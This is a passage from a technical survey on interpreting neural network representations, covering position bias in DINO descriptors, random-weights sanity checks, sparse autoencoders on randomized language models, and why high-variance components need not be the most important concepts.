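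This is good evidence that the training objective causes the pattern to persist, although the runs also differed in whether they hid patches, because the loss requires hidden patches. Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches gives a network strong priors about what a patch contains, and that these priors show up when the input is noise. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments test only the effect of the loss.

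### Descriptors that record position

Part of what a network adds is information about where each patch is. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its descriptor. They used microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere, as well as white noise, so that the probes could not rely on regularities such as the sky being at the top. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average position:

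| Network | Training | Microscope images | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | No labels | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2, base | No labels | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small | No labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Standard vision transformer, base | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP, base | Captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Some channels of DINOv2 were almost pure gradients across the image, regardless of its content. DINOv3's high score is surprising because the model encodes only the relative positions of patches, a design meant to keep absolute position out of the descriptors. In a small simulation, Pawlowsky and colleagues found that a single layer with this kind of encoding could still learn to output absolute positions.

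When Pawlowsky and colleagues used k-means, which needs no labels, to cluster DINOv2's descriptors of a uniform metal alloy, the clusters divided the image by position. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, and the clusters were generally good on ordinary photographs. To fix it, they replaced the network's position encoding with one that only weakens attention between distant patches, then briefly trained the network to reproduce its old descriptors. In DINOv2's small model, this reduced R² on the microscope images from 0.86 to −0.06, while accuracy at labeling the regions of ordinary photographs stayed about the same.

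Position bias and the noise pattern overlap, but a linear probe can recover position equally well from a strong or a faint direction, whereas cosine similarity depends on how strong the direction is. The original DINO can therefore encode position quite clearly and still group objects well. This difference also explains why looking for position alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues tested a method that removes the directions that predict position. It raised the score of DINOv3's base model from 42.5 to 56.0, about half the gain of their own correction, but raised that of DINOv2's base model only from 47.7 to 49.6.

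### Recovering object maps in networks trained with labels

Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, offer evidence that training on ImageNet's labels does teach a network to separate objects from their surroundings, even though LOST scored only 16.9 with a transformer trained this way. They followed the leading components of the final patch tokens back through the layers and measured how finely the resulting maps varied across the image. In DINO the maps became smoother from layer to layer, but in the label-trained DeiT-III the MLPs of the middle layers added fine variations that broke up the shapes of objects.

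Wróbel and colleagues then trained only the MLPs and the final classifier for about 1,300 more steps, with a penalty for adding fine variation. TokenCut's CorLoc on VOC 2007 rose from 21.2 to 35.7 for DeiT-III and from 11.1 to 41.0 for another label-trained transformer, FlexiViT. Classification accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. Both models remained well below DINO, which scored 57.4 in this CorLoc test.

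Unlike the correction by Lin and colleagues, this procedure changes the network's weights, so some of the improvement may be newly learned. More direct evidence comes from DeiT-III before the extra training. In its eighth layer, the class token's attention in the best head overlapped objects by 43.8%, more than in any layer of DINO (39.2%). By the last layer, the overlap had dropped to 17.0%. The network had evidently separated objects from the background at an intermediate layer, and a method applied only to the last layer would have missed this.

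### Which pixels a convolutional descriptor reflects

In a convolutional network, information cannot jump between distant positions in one step, but it still spreads. The region of the image that can influence a cell is the cell's receptive field. A layer with filters k cells wide enlarges it from r to

$$r' = r+(k-1)\,j$$

where j is the distance in pixels between neighboring cells of the layer's input. Because j doubles each time the grid shrinks by half, the later layers add the most. For VGG-16, the calculation gives a receptive field of 212 by 212 pixels after the last convolutional stage. Each of the 49 cells sits above a square of 32 by 32 pixels but can draw on an area 44 times as large, nearly the whole of a 224-pixel image.

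Some of these pixels affect a unit's activation more than others. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* measured their influence directly by covering parts of many images and recording how the activation changed.

The measured receptive fields in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in later layers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives a mathematical reason. In many cases, a pixel's influence follows a bell curve that is highest at the center of the receptive field and falls off quickly toward its edges. A descriptor's response also moves with the object, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. These facts help explain why DDT's boxes are so often correct, even though DDT only enlarges a coarse map to the size of the image.

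A particular cell may still not match the part of the image beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) gradually altered an image to push the activations at one cell toward zero, then mapped which pixels had changed. In a picture of a bear, some cells of a 101-layer network depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a shallower face recognition network, the top row of cells reflected the pixels beneath it, but in deeper ones it drew on the center of the face. These individual examples show that a cell can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, but not how common this is.

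Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, devised a way to measure the problem over a whole collection of images. They studied classifiers that compare an image's descriptors with stored examples of parts, such as a bird's wing, and draw a box around the best match. Their test changes only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that weaken the match most. If the descriptor depended only on pixels inside the box, the match would stay the same. In one example, the activation fell by 75%, and in another the box moved. The test therefore measures how much outside pixels can affect a descriptor, which may be more than they do in ordinary pictures.

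Convolutional networks also add patterns at the image's edges. Filters there extend past the border, and networks usually fill the missing positions with zeros. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that this padding produces consistent marks in the activation maps that resemble nothing in the input, and that it can suppress the response to small objects in the affected areas. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that networks devote between 1% and 3% of their complexity to the border. A label-free method could mistake a response to padding for a visual concept, so a factor that is always active along the edge may reflect padding rather than image content.

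Even a heat map that places an object correctly can mislead about what the network uses. Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining a classifier's decision, gives each channel a single weight α_v according to its average effect on the class score, and adds up the weighted channel maps B_v:

$$\text{heat}(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_v \alpha_v B_v(i,j)\Big)$$

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a variant of VGG-16 whose classifier could not use the bottom nine of the last grid's fourteen rows. The other five rows correspond in position to the top 80 rows of pixels but depend on the top 170, so only the bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there, because it gives a positive weight to a channel that matters in the upper part of the image and applies that weight wherever the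 channel is active. Maps from DDT and Deep Feature Factorization could be misread in the same way, since both methods compute them from the descriptors alone, regardless of which cells the later layers use.

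## Untrained networks can pass the same tests

Some regularities in a network's descriptors exist before training begins. A convolutional layer with random weights still responds alike to similar patches of an image, and a language model with random weights still gives the same word the same starting vector. To find out whether training matters, one can randomize the weights and run the same method again on the same inputs. If the method finds the same thing, the finding is no evidence that the network learned it. (Lin and colleagues' test with white noise did the reverse, keeping the trained weights and removing the content of the images.)

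### The random-weights control

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes this control for heat maps that show which pixels affect a classifier's output. It randomizes the weights of the whole network or of one layer at a time, then compares the new maps with the originals. A map that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it is no use for debugging the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Let T_obs be a method's score on the trained network and T_b its score on the b-th of B randomized networks. Then

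$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b : T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. A test at the usual 5% level needs about 20 random networks, because with 20 the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, linear classifiers used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on activations from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Classifiers can work on a random network because it still gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, which a classifier can learn to associate with negative and positive reviews.

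### Locating objects without training

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, applied the control to SCDA, which looks for objects by adding up the channels at each grid cell. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with ImageNet-trained weights and with three random draws of weights. For comparison, they tested a vision transformer and class activation maps (CAM), which weight each channel by its importance to the classifier before adding. The table gives the percentage of boxes that overlapped the annotated box by at least half, on ImageNet and on the bird photographs of CUB-200:

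| Method | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA, ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| SCDA, vision transformer | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Training ResNet-50 on more than a million labeled pictures improved SCDA's score by only 3.7 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on the birds. The random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the improvement is probably real.

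The last row shows how much of each score is trivial. Many ImageNet pictures show one large object, so a box around the whole picture is correct 38.8% of the time. Above that baseline, the random network achieved 9.4 of the trained network's 13.1 points on ImageNet, or 72%. The bird result is more convincing because the trivial score is much lower and the random network achieved 22.7 of the trained network's 25.7 points above it, or 88%.

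CAM depends much more on training. With random weights, its ImageNet score falls below that of the whole-image box. This is expected, because CAM uses the classifier's weights to determine which channels matter, and random weights make that choice arbitrary. SCDA treats all channels equally, so it does not need these weights.

Cao and Wu probably tested a weaker form of SCDA than the original. They describe thresholding the map but don't mention keeping only the largest connected region, and their 44.8% for the trained network is close to what Wei and colleagues got for birds without that step. The full method might show a larger gap between trained and random weights if training makes the main region more compact.

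The random network's maps contain information about objects. Cao and Wu used them to swap the backgrounds of training pictures while another network learned from 10,000 unlabeled images. On a strict measure of object detection, the resulting network scored 48.5, compared with 47.4 when they swapped patches at random and 45.9 when they swapped nothing. A result that fails the random-weights control can therefore be correct and useful, even though it isn't evidence of learning.

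### Why would random weights favor objects?

Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects. Many convolutional networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If plain regions produce more zeros, their activations add up to a smaller total across channels, and SCDA assigns those regions to the background.

Their own experiments support this only in part. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid function, which maps every number to between 0 and 1, lowered the random network's score from 41.8 to 22.6 on the birds but only from 48.2 to 45.5 on ImageNet. With the arctangent, which is also bounded, both scores fell below those of the whole-image box. Greater depth also raised the scores, from 42.1 on ImageNet and 31.8 on the birds with one block of layers in each of the network's four main stages to 50.0 and 45.0 with twice the usual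 number of blocks.

The result for softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), does not fit the conjecture as stated. Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU that never outputs zero, yet the random network scored better with it than with ReLU, at 51.0 on ImageNet and 51.6 on the birds. Evidently, a random network can score this well without silencing any channel completely.

A small calculation suggests what these functions have in common. Random filters are about as likely to give a positive response as a negative one, so consider two channels that receive opposite inputs. The inputs are weak in a plain region, say +0.5 and −0.5, and strong in a textured one, say +4 and −4. SCDA adds up the two outputs:

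| Function | Sum in the plain region | Sum in the textured region |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Softplus | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Sigmoid | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Arctangent | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU and softplus, positive responses can grow without limit while negative ones shrink toward zero, so the sum increases with the strength of the response. With the sigmoid and the arctangent, the two channels cancel, so the sum carries no information about texture. Cao and Wu likewise note that the functions that work well suppress negative values and leave positive ones unbounded. The calculation doesn't explain every result, since the sigmoid still did fairly well on ImageNet.

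The texture part of the conjecture remains untested because Cao and Wu did not measure how much texture the objects and backgrounds had. Photographs of plain objects on busy backgrounds, such as a white plate on a patterned tablecloth, would test it well. If the conjecture is right, a random network should mark the tablecloth.

Texture may not be the only factor. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) cites a 2011 explanation that random weights work well in object recognition because convolution followed by pooling naturally responds to particular spatial frequencies and tolerates shifts in position.

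### Other architectures and other methods

The gap between trained and random weights was much larger for the vision transformer, at 10.4 points on ImageNet and 16.7 on the birds. Cao and Wu conclude that the tendency to mark objects is specific to convolutional networks, but their other results show that it also depends on the network's particular design. A random VGG-16, which is convolutional, scored 40.8 and 33.5, about the same as the random transformer, and the older convolutional network AlexNet scored only 34.6 and 24.8.

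These experiments did not test DDT or NMF directly, and there appears to be no published test of either with random weights. DDT might well find objects in a random network when each picture shows one object against a plain background, because the overall strength of the activations could be the main source of variation. Its results on crowded pictures would be harder to reproduce. To separate bicycles from people and signs, which also have plenty of texture, DDT would need the random network to produce a similar pattern of activations for the bicycles in each picture.

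The closest published test of principal components used text. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some components of a randomly initialized BERT's activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% level. But the test covered many components in many layers, and about one in twenty comparisons passes that threshold by chance. According to the paper, the correlations would probably not survive a correction for this, so they illustrate the danger of searching many components for a meaningful one.

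Some evidence already suggests that training matters for LOST. It did far worse with a label-trained transformer than with DINO, so the vision transformer architecture alone cannot explain its success.

The control's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested heat maps on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Maps from trained networks highlighted that object and looked clearly different from maps of random networks, even for methods that earlier randomization tests had cast doubt on. When an image contains a single prominent object, a trained network and a random one may mark the same region for different reasons. This may partly explain Cao and Wu's close scores, since both of their collections consist largely of such images.

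### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers often read each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, called a feature, as a concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model with its original starting weights, before any training.
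- **Fully re-randomized:** every table of weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained table.
- **Re-randomized except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the model's input and output.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random input vector every time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent vector.

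To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had a large language model write a description of it from examples, then use the description to judge whether passages had the right tokens highlighted. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1. In samples of 100 features per layer, the trained and random models' scores were much closer to each other than to the noise control's. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the noise control. The two re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, perhaps because they kept the scale of the trained model's weights.

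What did separate the trained model from the random ones was the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Heap and colleagues list 16 randomly chosen features for several versions of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. Their averages show the difference:

| Version | Description score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
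|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The samples are small, but the full results follow the same pattern. In the random models, most features at every depth represented a single token. One in layer 28 was active on the ampersand and had a perfect score. In the trained model, features in later layers covered more varied tokens. One in layer 16, for example, represented numbers used as identifiers and scored 0.96. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high description score. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the noise control has it too.

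The examples also show that a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. One feature of the fully re-randomized model was active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". The language model described it as polite expressions of gratitude, and the feature still scored 0.95.

### Structure that was already in the data

One could reply that nothing has gone wrong here. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so an autoencoder that finds this structure is working properly. Heap and colleagues show why this is plausible. Suppose that an input vector x is a mixture of a few entries from a dictionary D, with coefficients z that are mostly zero. Multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

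$$x=Dz\quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)z$$

Multiplying by W gives a mixture of equally few entries, with the same coefficients, from the dictionary WD. An autoencoder may therefore be able to recover the same features even if W is random. The noise control is consistent with this explanation. It keeps all the trained weights and removes only the link between a token and its vector, and the description scores fall to chance.

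Random networks may make activations look sparse whatever the input, as well as preserving sparsity already in the data. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU units. Before the data passed through the network, an autoencoder needed far fewer active entries to rebuild sparse mixtures than to rebuild random vectors without such structure. Afterward, the difference was slight. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

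Even if the reply is right, the features still come from the data. A feature for the word "vegetables" in a random model reflects a real regularity in the text and in how the model represents tokens. Finding the same feature in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training produced it. The evidence of learning is how much the trained network adds to the random one, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues.

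The answer also depends on which weights one randomizes. In another experiment in that paper, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. R² was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.38 after the text had passed through all the later layers with their weights randomized. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. Because the embeddings came from the trained model in both cases, this comparison measures only what the later layers learned about geography.

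The control can also strongly support a claim of learning. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They compared the features with a protein database's annotations of binding sites, structural motifs and other biological concepts. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept in the trained model, and none did when its weights were randomized. The randomized model still yielded hundreds of features for individual amino acids, much as the random Pythia models yielded features for individual tokens. However, the comparison with biological concepts depended on the database, whose concepts accounted for less than 20% of the trained model's features.

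## Why the largest variation need not be the most important concept

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show whether training produced a pattern, but not whether the network relies on it. Many label-free methods start with whatever varies most in the descriptors. DDT uses the direction of greatest variance. k-means, NMF and sparse autoencoders minimize a squared error, which falls more when they reproduce a large variation than a small one. Reading the results as the network's main concepts therefore assumes that variance is a proxy for importance.

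Statisticians knew about this problem long before neural networks were common. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives four examples in which components with small variance are as important for predicting another variable as those with large variance. It describes a growing misconception that small-variance components are very rarely useful for such predictions.

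### When brightness varies more than the object

Suppose that the network in the worked example for DDT has a third channel, which responds to brightness. Image one is bright and image two is dark, so the channel's activation is 4 in every cell of image one and 0 in every cell of image two. The mean descriptor is now (1.5, 2.5, 2), and the covariance table is

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.75&0\\-0.75&0.75&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

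The zeros reflect that brightness is unrelated to the object, since both images have one object cell and three background cells. The eigenvalues are 4, 1.5 and 0. Brightness has the largest, so the first component is (0, 0, 1), and the direction that separates the object from the background is now the second:

| Cell | Descriptor | Score on first component | Score on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
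| Object, image one | (3, 1, 4) | +2 | +2.12 |
| Background, image one | (1, 3, 4) | +2 | −0.71 |
| Object, image two | (3, 1, 0) | −2 | +2.12 |
| Background, image two | (1, 3, 0) | −2 | −0.71 |

DDT would mark all of image one as the object and classify image two as not containing it. Reversing the sign would only swap these results. A brightness difference of b between the images has a variance of b²/4, so brightness becomes the largest source of variation once b exceeds about 2.45.

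Subtracting each image's own mean descriptor would remove the brightness difference, but it would also make the scores within every image average zero. An image without the object would then still have cells with positive scores, unless all its cells were identical. The subtraction also would not help with a shadow that covers part of an image.

Whether brightness matters to the network depends on the later layers. Suppose the next layer computes a weighted sum y = wᵀx. If λ_j is the variance along component ξ_j, the variance of y is

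$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\sum_j \lambda_j\,(w^{\top}\xi_j)^2$$

With the weights w = (1, −1, 0), brightness contributes nothing to y, while the second component contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. PCA ranks the components by λ_j and ignores the weights. A channel's variance is also partly arbitrary. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying a channel by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the channel's variance 100 times as large.

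Something similar can happen with real images. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use descriptors from DINOv2, iBOT and a variant of DINOv2 to plan how to move a ball through a maze. In all three networks, the first component mainly reflected the background and layout. When the researchers kept the position the same but changed the background, DINOv2's representations lay far apart along this component. The researchers caution that other networks or environments may behave differently.

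The descriptors still contained the information needed for planning. A planner that used DINOv2's descriptors directly reached the goal in 80% of trials, but changing the background reduced its success rate by up to 40% in relative terms. Toso and colleagues trained a small additional network to give similar representations to situations that develop in similar ways. With this network, the planner succeeded in 78% of trials, and no change of background lowered its success rate by more than 2.6%. DINOv2 did not change, so its descriptors must already have contained the ball's position.

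### An easy and a hard feature

DINOv2 was not trained to solve mazes, so there was no particular reason for the ball to be prominent. The small networks of Lampinen and colleagues are a stricter test because they had to output both an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether four others have an odd sum). They output both without error, but the easy feature still explained about ten times as much of the variance as the hard one.

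For a feature that is either present or absent, the share of variance it explains has a simple form. Let p be the fraction of inputs that have the feature, and Δ the difference between the average activations with and without it. Then

$$\text{variance explained}=\frac{p(1-p)\,\|\Delta\|^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

A network can still use a feature that accounts for a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of Δ in a trained network, for one feature at a time. They could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the other, except when they moved extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as one would expect if its two average activations lie closer together. The output is therefore more sensitive to changes in the direction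 with less variance.

The researchers also simplified the activations by keeping only the leading principal components. With two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Dropping the leading components instead had the opposite effect. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even lower-ranked components.

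### Where the difference comes from

Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, but its variance kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated.

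How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks again learned all of them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a rare feature effectively receives fewer training updates and is learned later. But part of the difference would remain even if both features had the same Δ, because the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one.

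A further cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. The simplest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it using two units that stand for "at least one" and "not both", or two units that stand for "only the first" and "only the second":

| Inputs | XOR | "At least one", "not both" | "Only the first", "only the second" |
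|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The next layer can compute XOR from either pair by adding the two activations (and subtracting 1 for the first pair). The first pair, "at least one" and "not both", gives the same activations for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second pair gives the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair discards information that the other keeps, so neither pair can be computed from the other.

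If all four inputs are equally common, Δ is (0.5, 0.5) for both pairs, up to sign. By the formula above, XOR explains 0.125 of a total variance of 0.375, or one third. That is low for units whose only purpose is to compute XOR. An easy feature explains all the variance of a unit that simply copies it.

To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance they could predict from the full pattern of the four inputs behind the hard feature, instead of only from whether the inputs' sum was odd. This alone did not close the gap. When they also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance. So the two causes together explain most of the difference. But the correction requires knowing which inputs matter, and this isn't known at the start of a label-free search.

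No fixed rule corrects variance for this bias, because it does not always favor the easy feature. In networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard feature explained slightly more variance. In ResNets trained to report the color, texture and shape of a single object, shape explained the most variance, even though the networks learned color first. When images contained three objects, color and texture explained more than shape. In transformers that reported features one after another, the features reported earlier generally explained more variance. All these networks were small and trained on artificial data, so the size of the bias in large networks remains uncertain.

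### Misleading comparisons between networks

Variance can also distort comparisons between networks. A common method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network. It then checks whether inputs that are far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other. Features with high variance influence these distances the most.

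Lampinen and colleagues show in their 2025 follow-up that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to one another, and in some cases they looked more similar to networks that computed easier features from the same inputs. In the original study, cosine distance, which is less obviously driven by variance, gave much the same results.

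A high similarity score may therefore mean only that two networks share their easiest features, and a low score does not prove that they compute different things. Likewise, if label-free methods find similar leading components in two networks, the rest of what the networks compute may still differ.

### A small component with a large effect in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from a large model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect that word's score at the current or a later position. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gave one direction per word.

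They then made a vector for each of many concepts by recording the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracting the average activations for a hundred other concepts. They split each vector into a mixture of 16 word directions and a remainder. The mixture accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

To compare the effects of the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the mixture for the chosen sport with the mixture for another put the new sport among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5%, although they had scaled all the changes to the same size. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they held the activations along the relevant word directions fixed.

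This comparison somewhat favors the word directions, because the researchers chose them for their effect on words in the output. It also measures only one kind of behavior. The model could still write fluently and analyze sentences when the researchers suppressed the word directions, so the remaining 93% of the variance evidently serves other purposes. A component's importance depends on what one wants to explain, so variance cannot determine it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a language model in which the direction of greatest variance had no effect on the output beyond the first position of the text.

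### Structure that leaves no trace in the covariance

In the brightness example, PCA still finds the object, but as the second component. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs data with a direction that PCA cannot find in any component. Each sample starts as random noise in a high-dimensional space, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Two hidden quantities, λ and ν, then shift it along two directions, u and v.

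In their main example, λ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ν depends only on the size of λ:

$$\nu=\begin{cases}-\sqrt2 & \text{if } |\lambda|<0.674\\ +\sqrt2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold makes the two values of ν equally likely. The value of λ determines ν, but λ and ν are uncorrelated. Each positive λ has an equally likely negative counterpart with the same ν, so their contributions to the average of λν cancel.

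The shift would still be visible as extra variance along v. The model therefore shrinks the data in that direction by a factor of √3, which brings the variance back to 1. A sample's coordinates along the two directions are then

$$x_u=\lambda+\text{noise},\qquad x_v=\frac{\nu+\text{noise}}{\sqrt3}$$

The variance is 2 along u and 1 in every other direction, and no two of these directions are correlated. PCA can find u because it has the largest variance, but it cannot distinguish v from a direction that contains only noise. Since all the remaining variances are equal, the lower components are arbitrary, and examining them one by one would not help find v.

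The link between the two quantities appears only in higher-order statistics. The average of λ²ν is about 1.2, not 0, because ν tends to be positive when λ is far from zero in either direction. Samples at either end of u therefore tend to lie on the positive side of v.

A very small autoencoder can detect this. It has a single unit, which computes s = wᵀx, applies an activation function σ, and rebuilds the sample as wσ(s). If w has length 1, the squared errors for a linear unit and a ReLU unit are

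$$E_{\text{linear}}=\|x\|^2-s^2,\qquad E_{\text{ReLU}}=\|x\|^2-\max(0,s)^2$$

Suppose that w starts equal to u and tilts slightly toward v. For samples at the positive end of u, the tilt tends to make s larger, which reduces the error. For samples at the negative end, it tends to bring s closer to zero, which increases the error in a linear autoencoder. These effects cancel there, so training does not tilt w. The ReLU unit reconstructs only samples with a positive s, so mostly the reduction in error remains, and training tilts w toward v.

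A nonlinear method can still miss v because it makes its own assumptions about which structure to look for. The activation function tanh treats positive and negative values symmetrically, and an autoencoder that uses it misses v in this example. Conde Mendes and colleagues predict that when the link between λ and ν first appears in the average of λ³ν instead, tanh can quickly pick it up while ReLU cannot.

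The formulas also show that the linear autoencoder always has the lower error for a given direction, because it also reconstructs samples with a negative s. Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned directions to predict which side of v each sample was on. The linear autoencoder's direction did no better than chance and the ReLU autoencoder's did substantially better, so choosing the method with the lower reconstruction error would have missed v.

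This example uses artificial data and a one-unit autoencoder, whose single direction mixes u and v instead of separating them. It proves that covariance can fail to detect dependence, but it does not show how often the activations of real networks contain such structure.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues discuss a more extreme case called homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. In a simplified version for addition, encrypting a digit means adding a secret random digit, called a key, and keeping only the last digit of the result. With keys 8 and 9, the digits 3 and 4 become 1 and 3. A computer without access to the keys or the original digits can add 1 and 3 to get 4. Someone who knows the keys can then subtract their sum, 17, from 4 to get −13, whose remainder after division by 10 is 7,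 the correct answer.

Each encrypted digit is equally likely, whatever the original digit, so neither PCA nor any other method can be used to learn anything about the originals from the encrypted digits alone. Fully homomorphic encryption is more complicated. It allows any calculation made up of additions and multiplications while keeping every intermediate result encrypted.

Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can calculate reliably without representing anything in a form that an observer can easily read. A system may therefore use a concept that we fail to find in its activations. But this is not evidence that trained networks encode concepts this way, since people design encryption to be unreadable and don't ordinarily train networks for that purpose. Lampinen and colleagues also note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints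 may push networks toward simpler representations.

Many networks also end in a weighted sum, so the layer before it has to represent the answer so that a weighted sum can recover it. The hard feature in the experiments above could be recovered this way, but PCA missed it because it had little variance.

### Examining the lower components

It is still reasonable to look at the largest components first. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy feature, which accounts for more of the variance, plays a causal role, so a method that finds only that feature is correct but incomplete. Variance can also influence later learning. When they trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that depended equally on both features, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one if both were highly predictive. They also cite research on ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features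 tended to matter more for the network's decisions, although complex ones mattered too.

Looking at the lower-variance components can also help. In the brightness example, the second component locates the object exactly as the first did before. But PCA gives no reason to prefer the second component, and someone has to recognize the object in its map. Real descriptors often have hundreds of components, and those with similar variances are hard to interpret separately. If two unrelated concepts have exactly the same variance, PCA can return any pair of perpendicular mixtures of them, because all such pairs fit the covariance equally well.

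Discarding the largest components is no safer. Lin and colleagues found that removing the leading components of real photographs helped TokenCut with DINOv3 but hurt it with DINOv2. Ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight has a different problem. In the easy-and-hard network, it would put most of the weight on dimensions that have no effect on the answers, because the output is only two numbers, each a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and only two dimensions of that layer can affect them.

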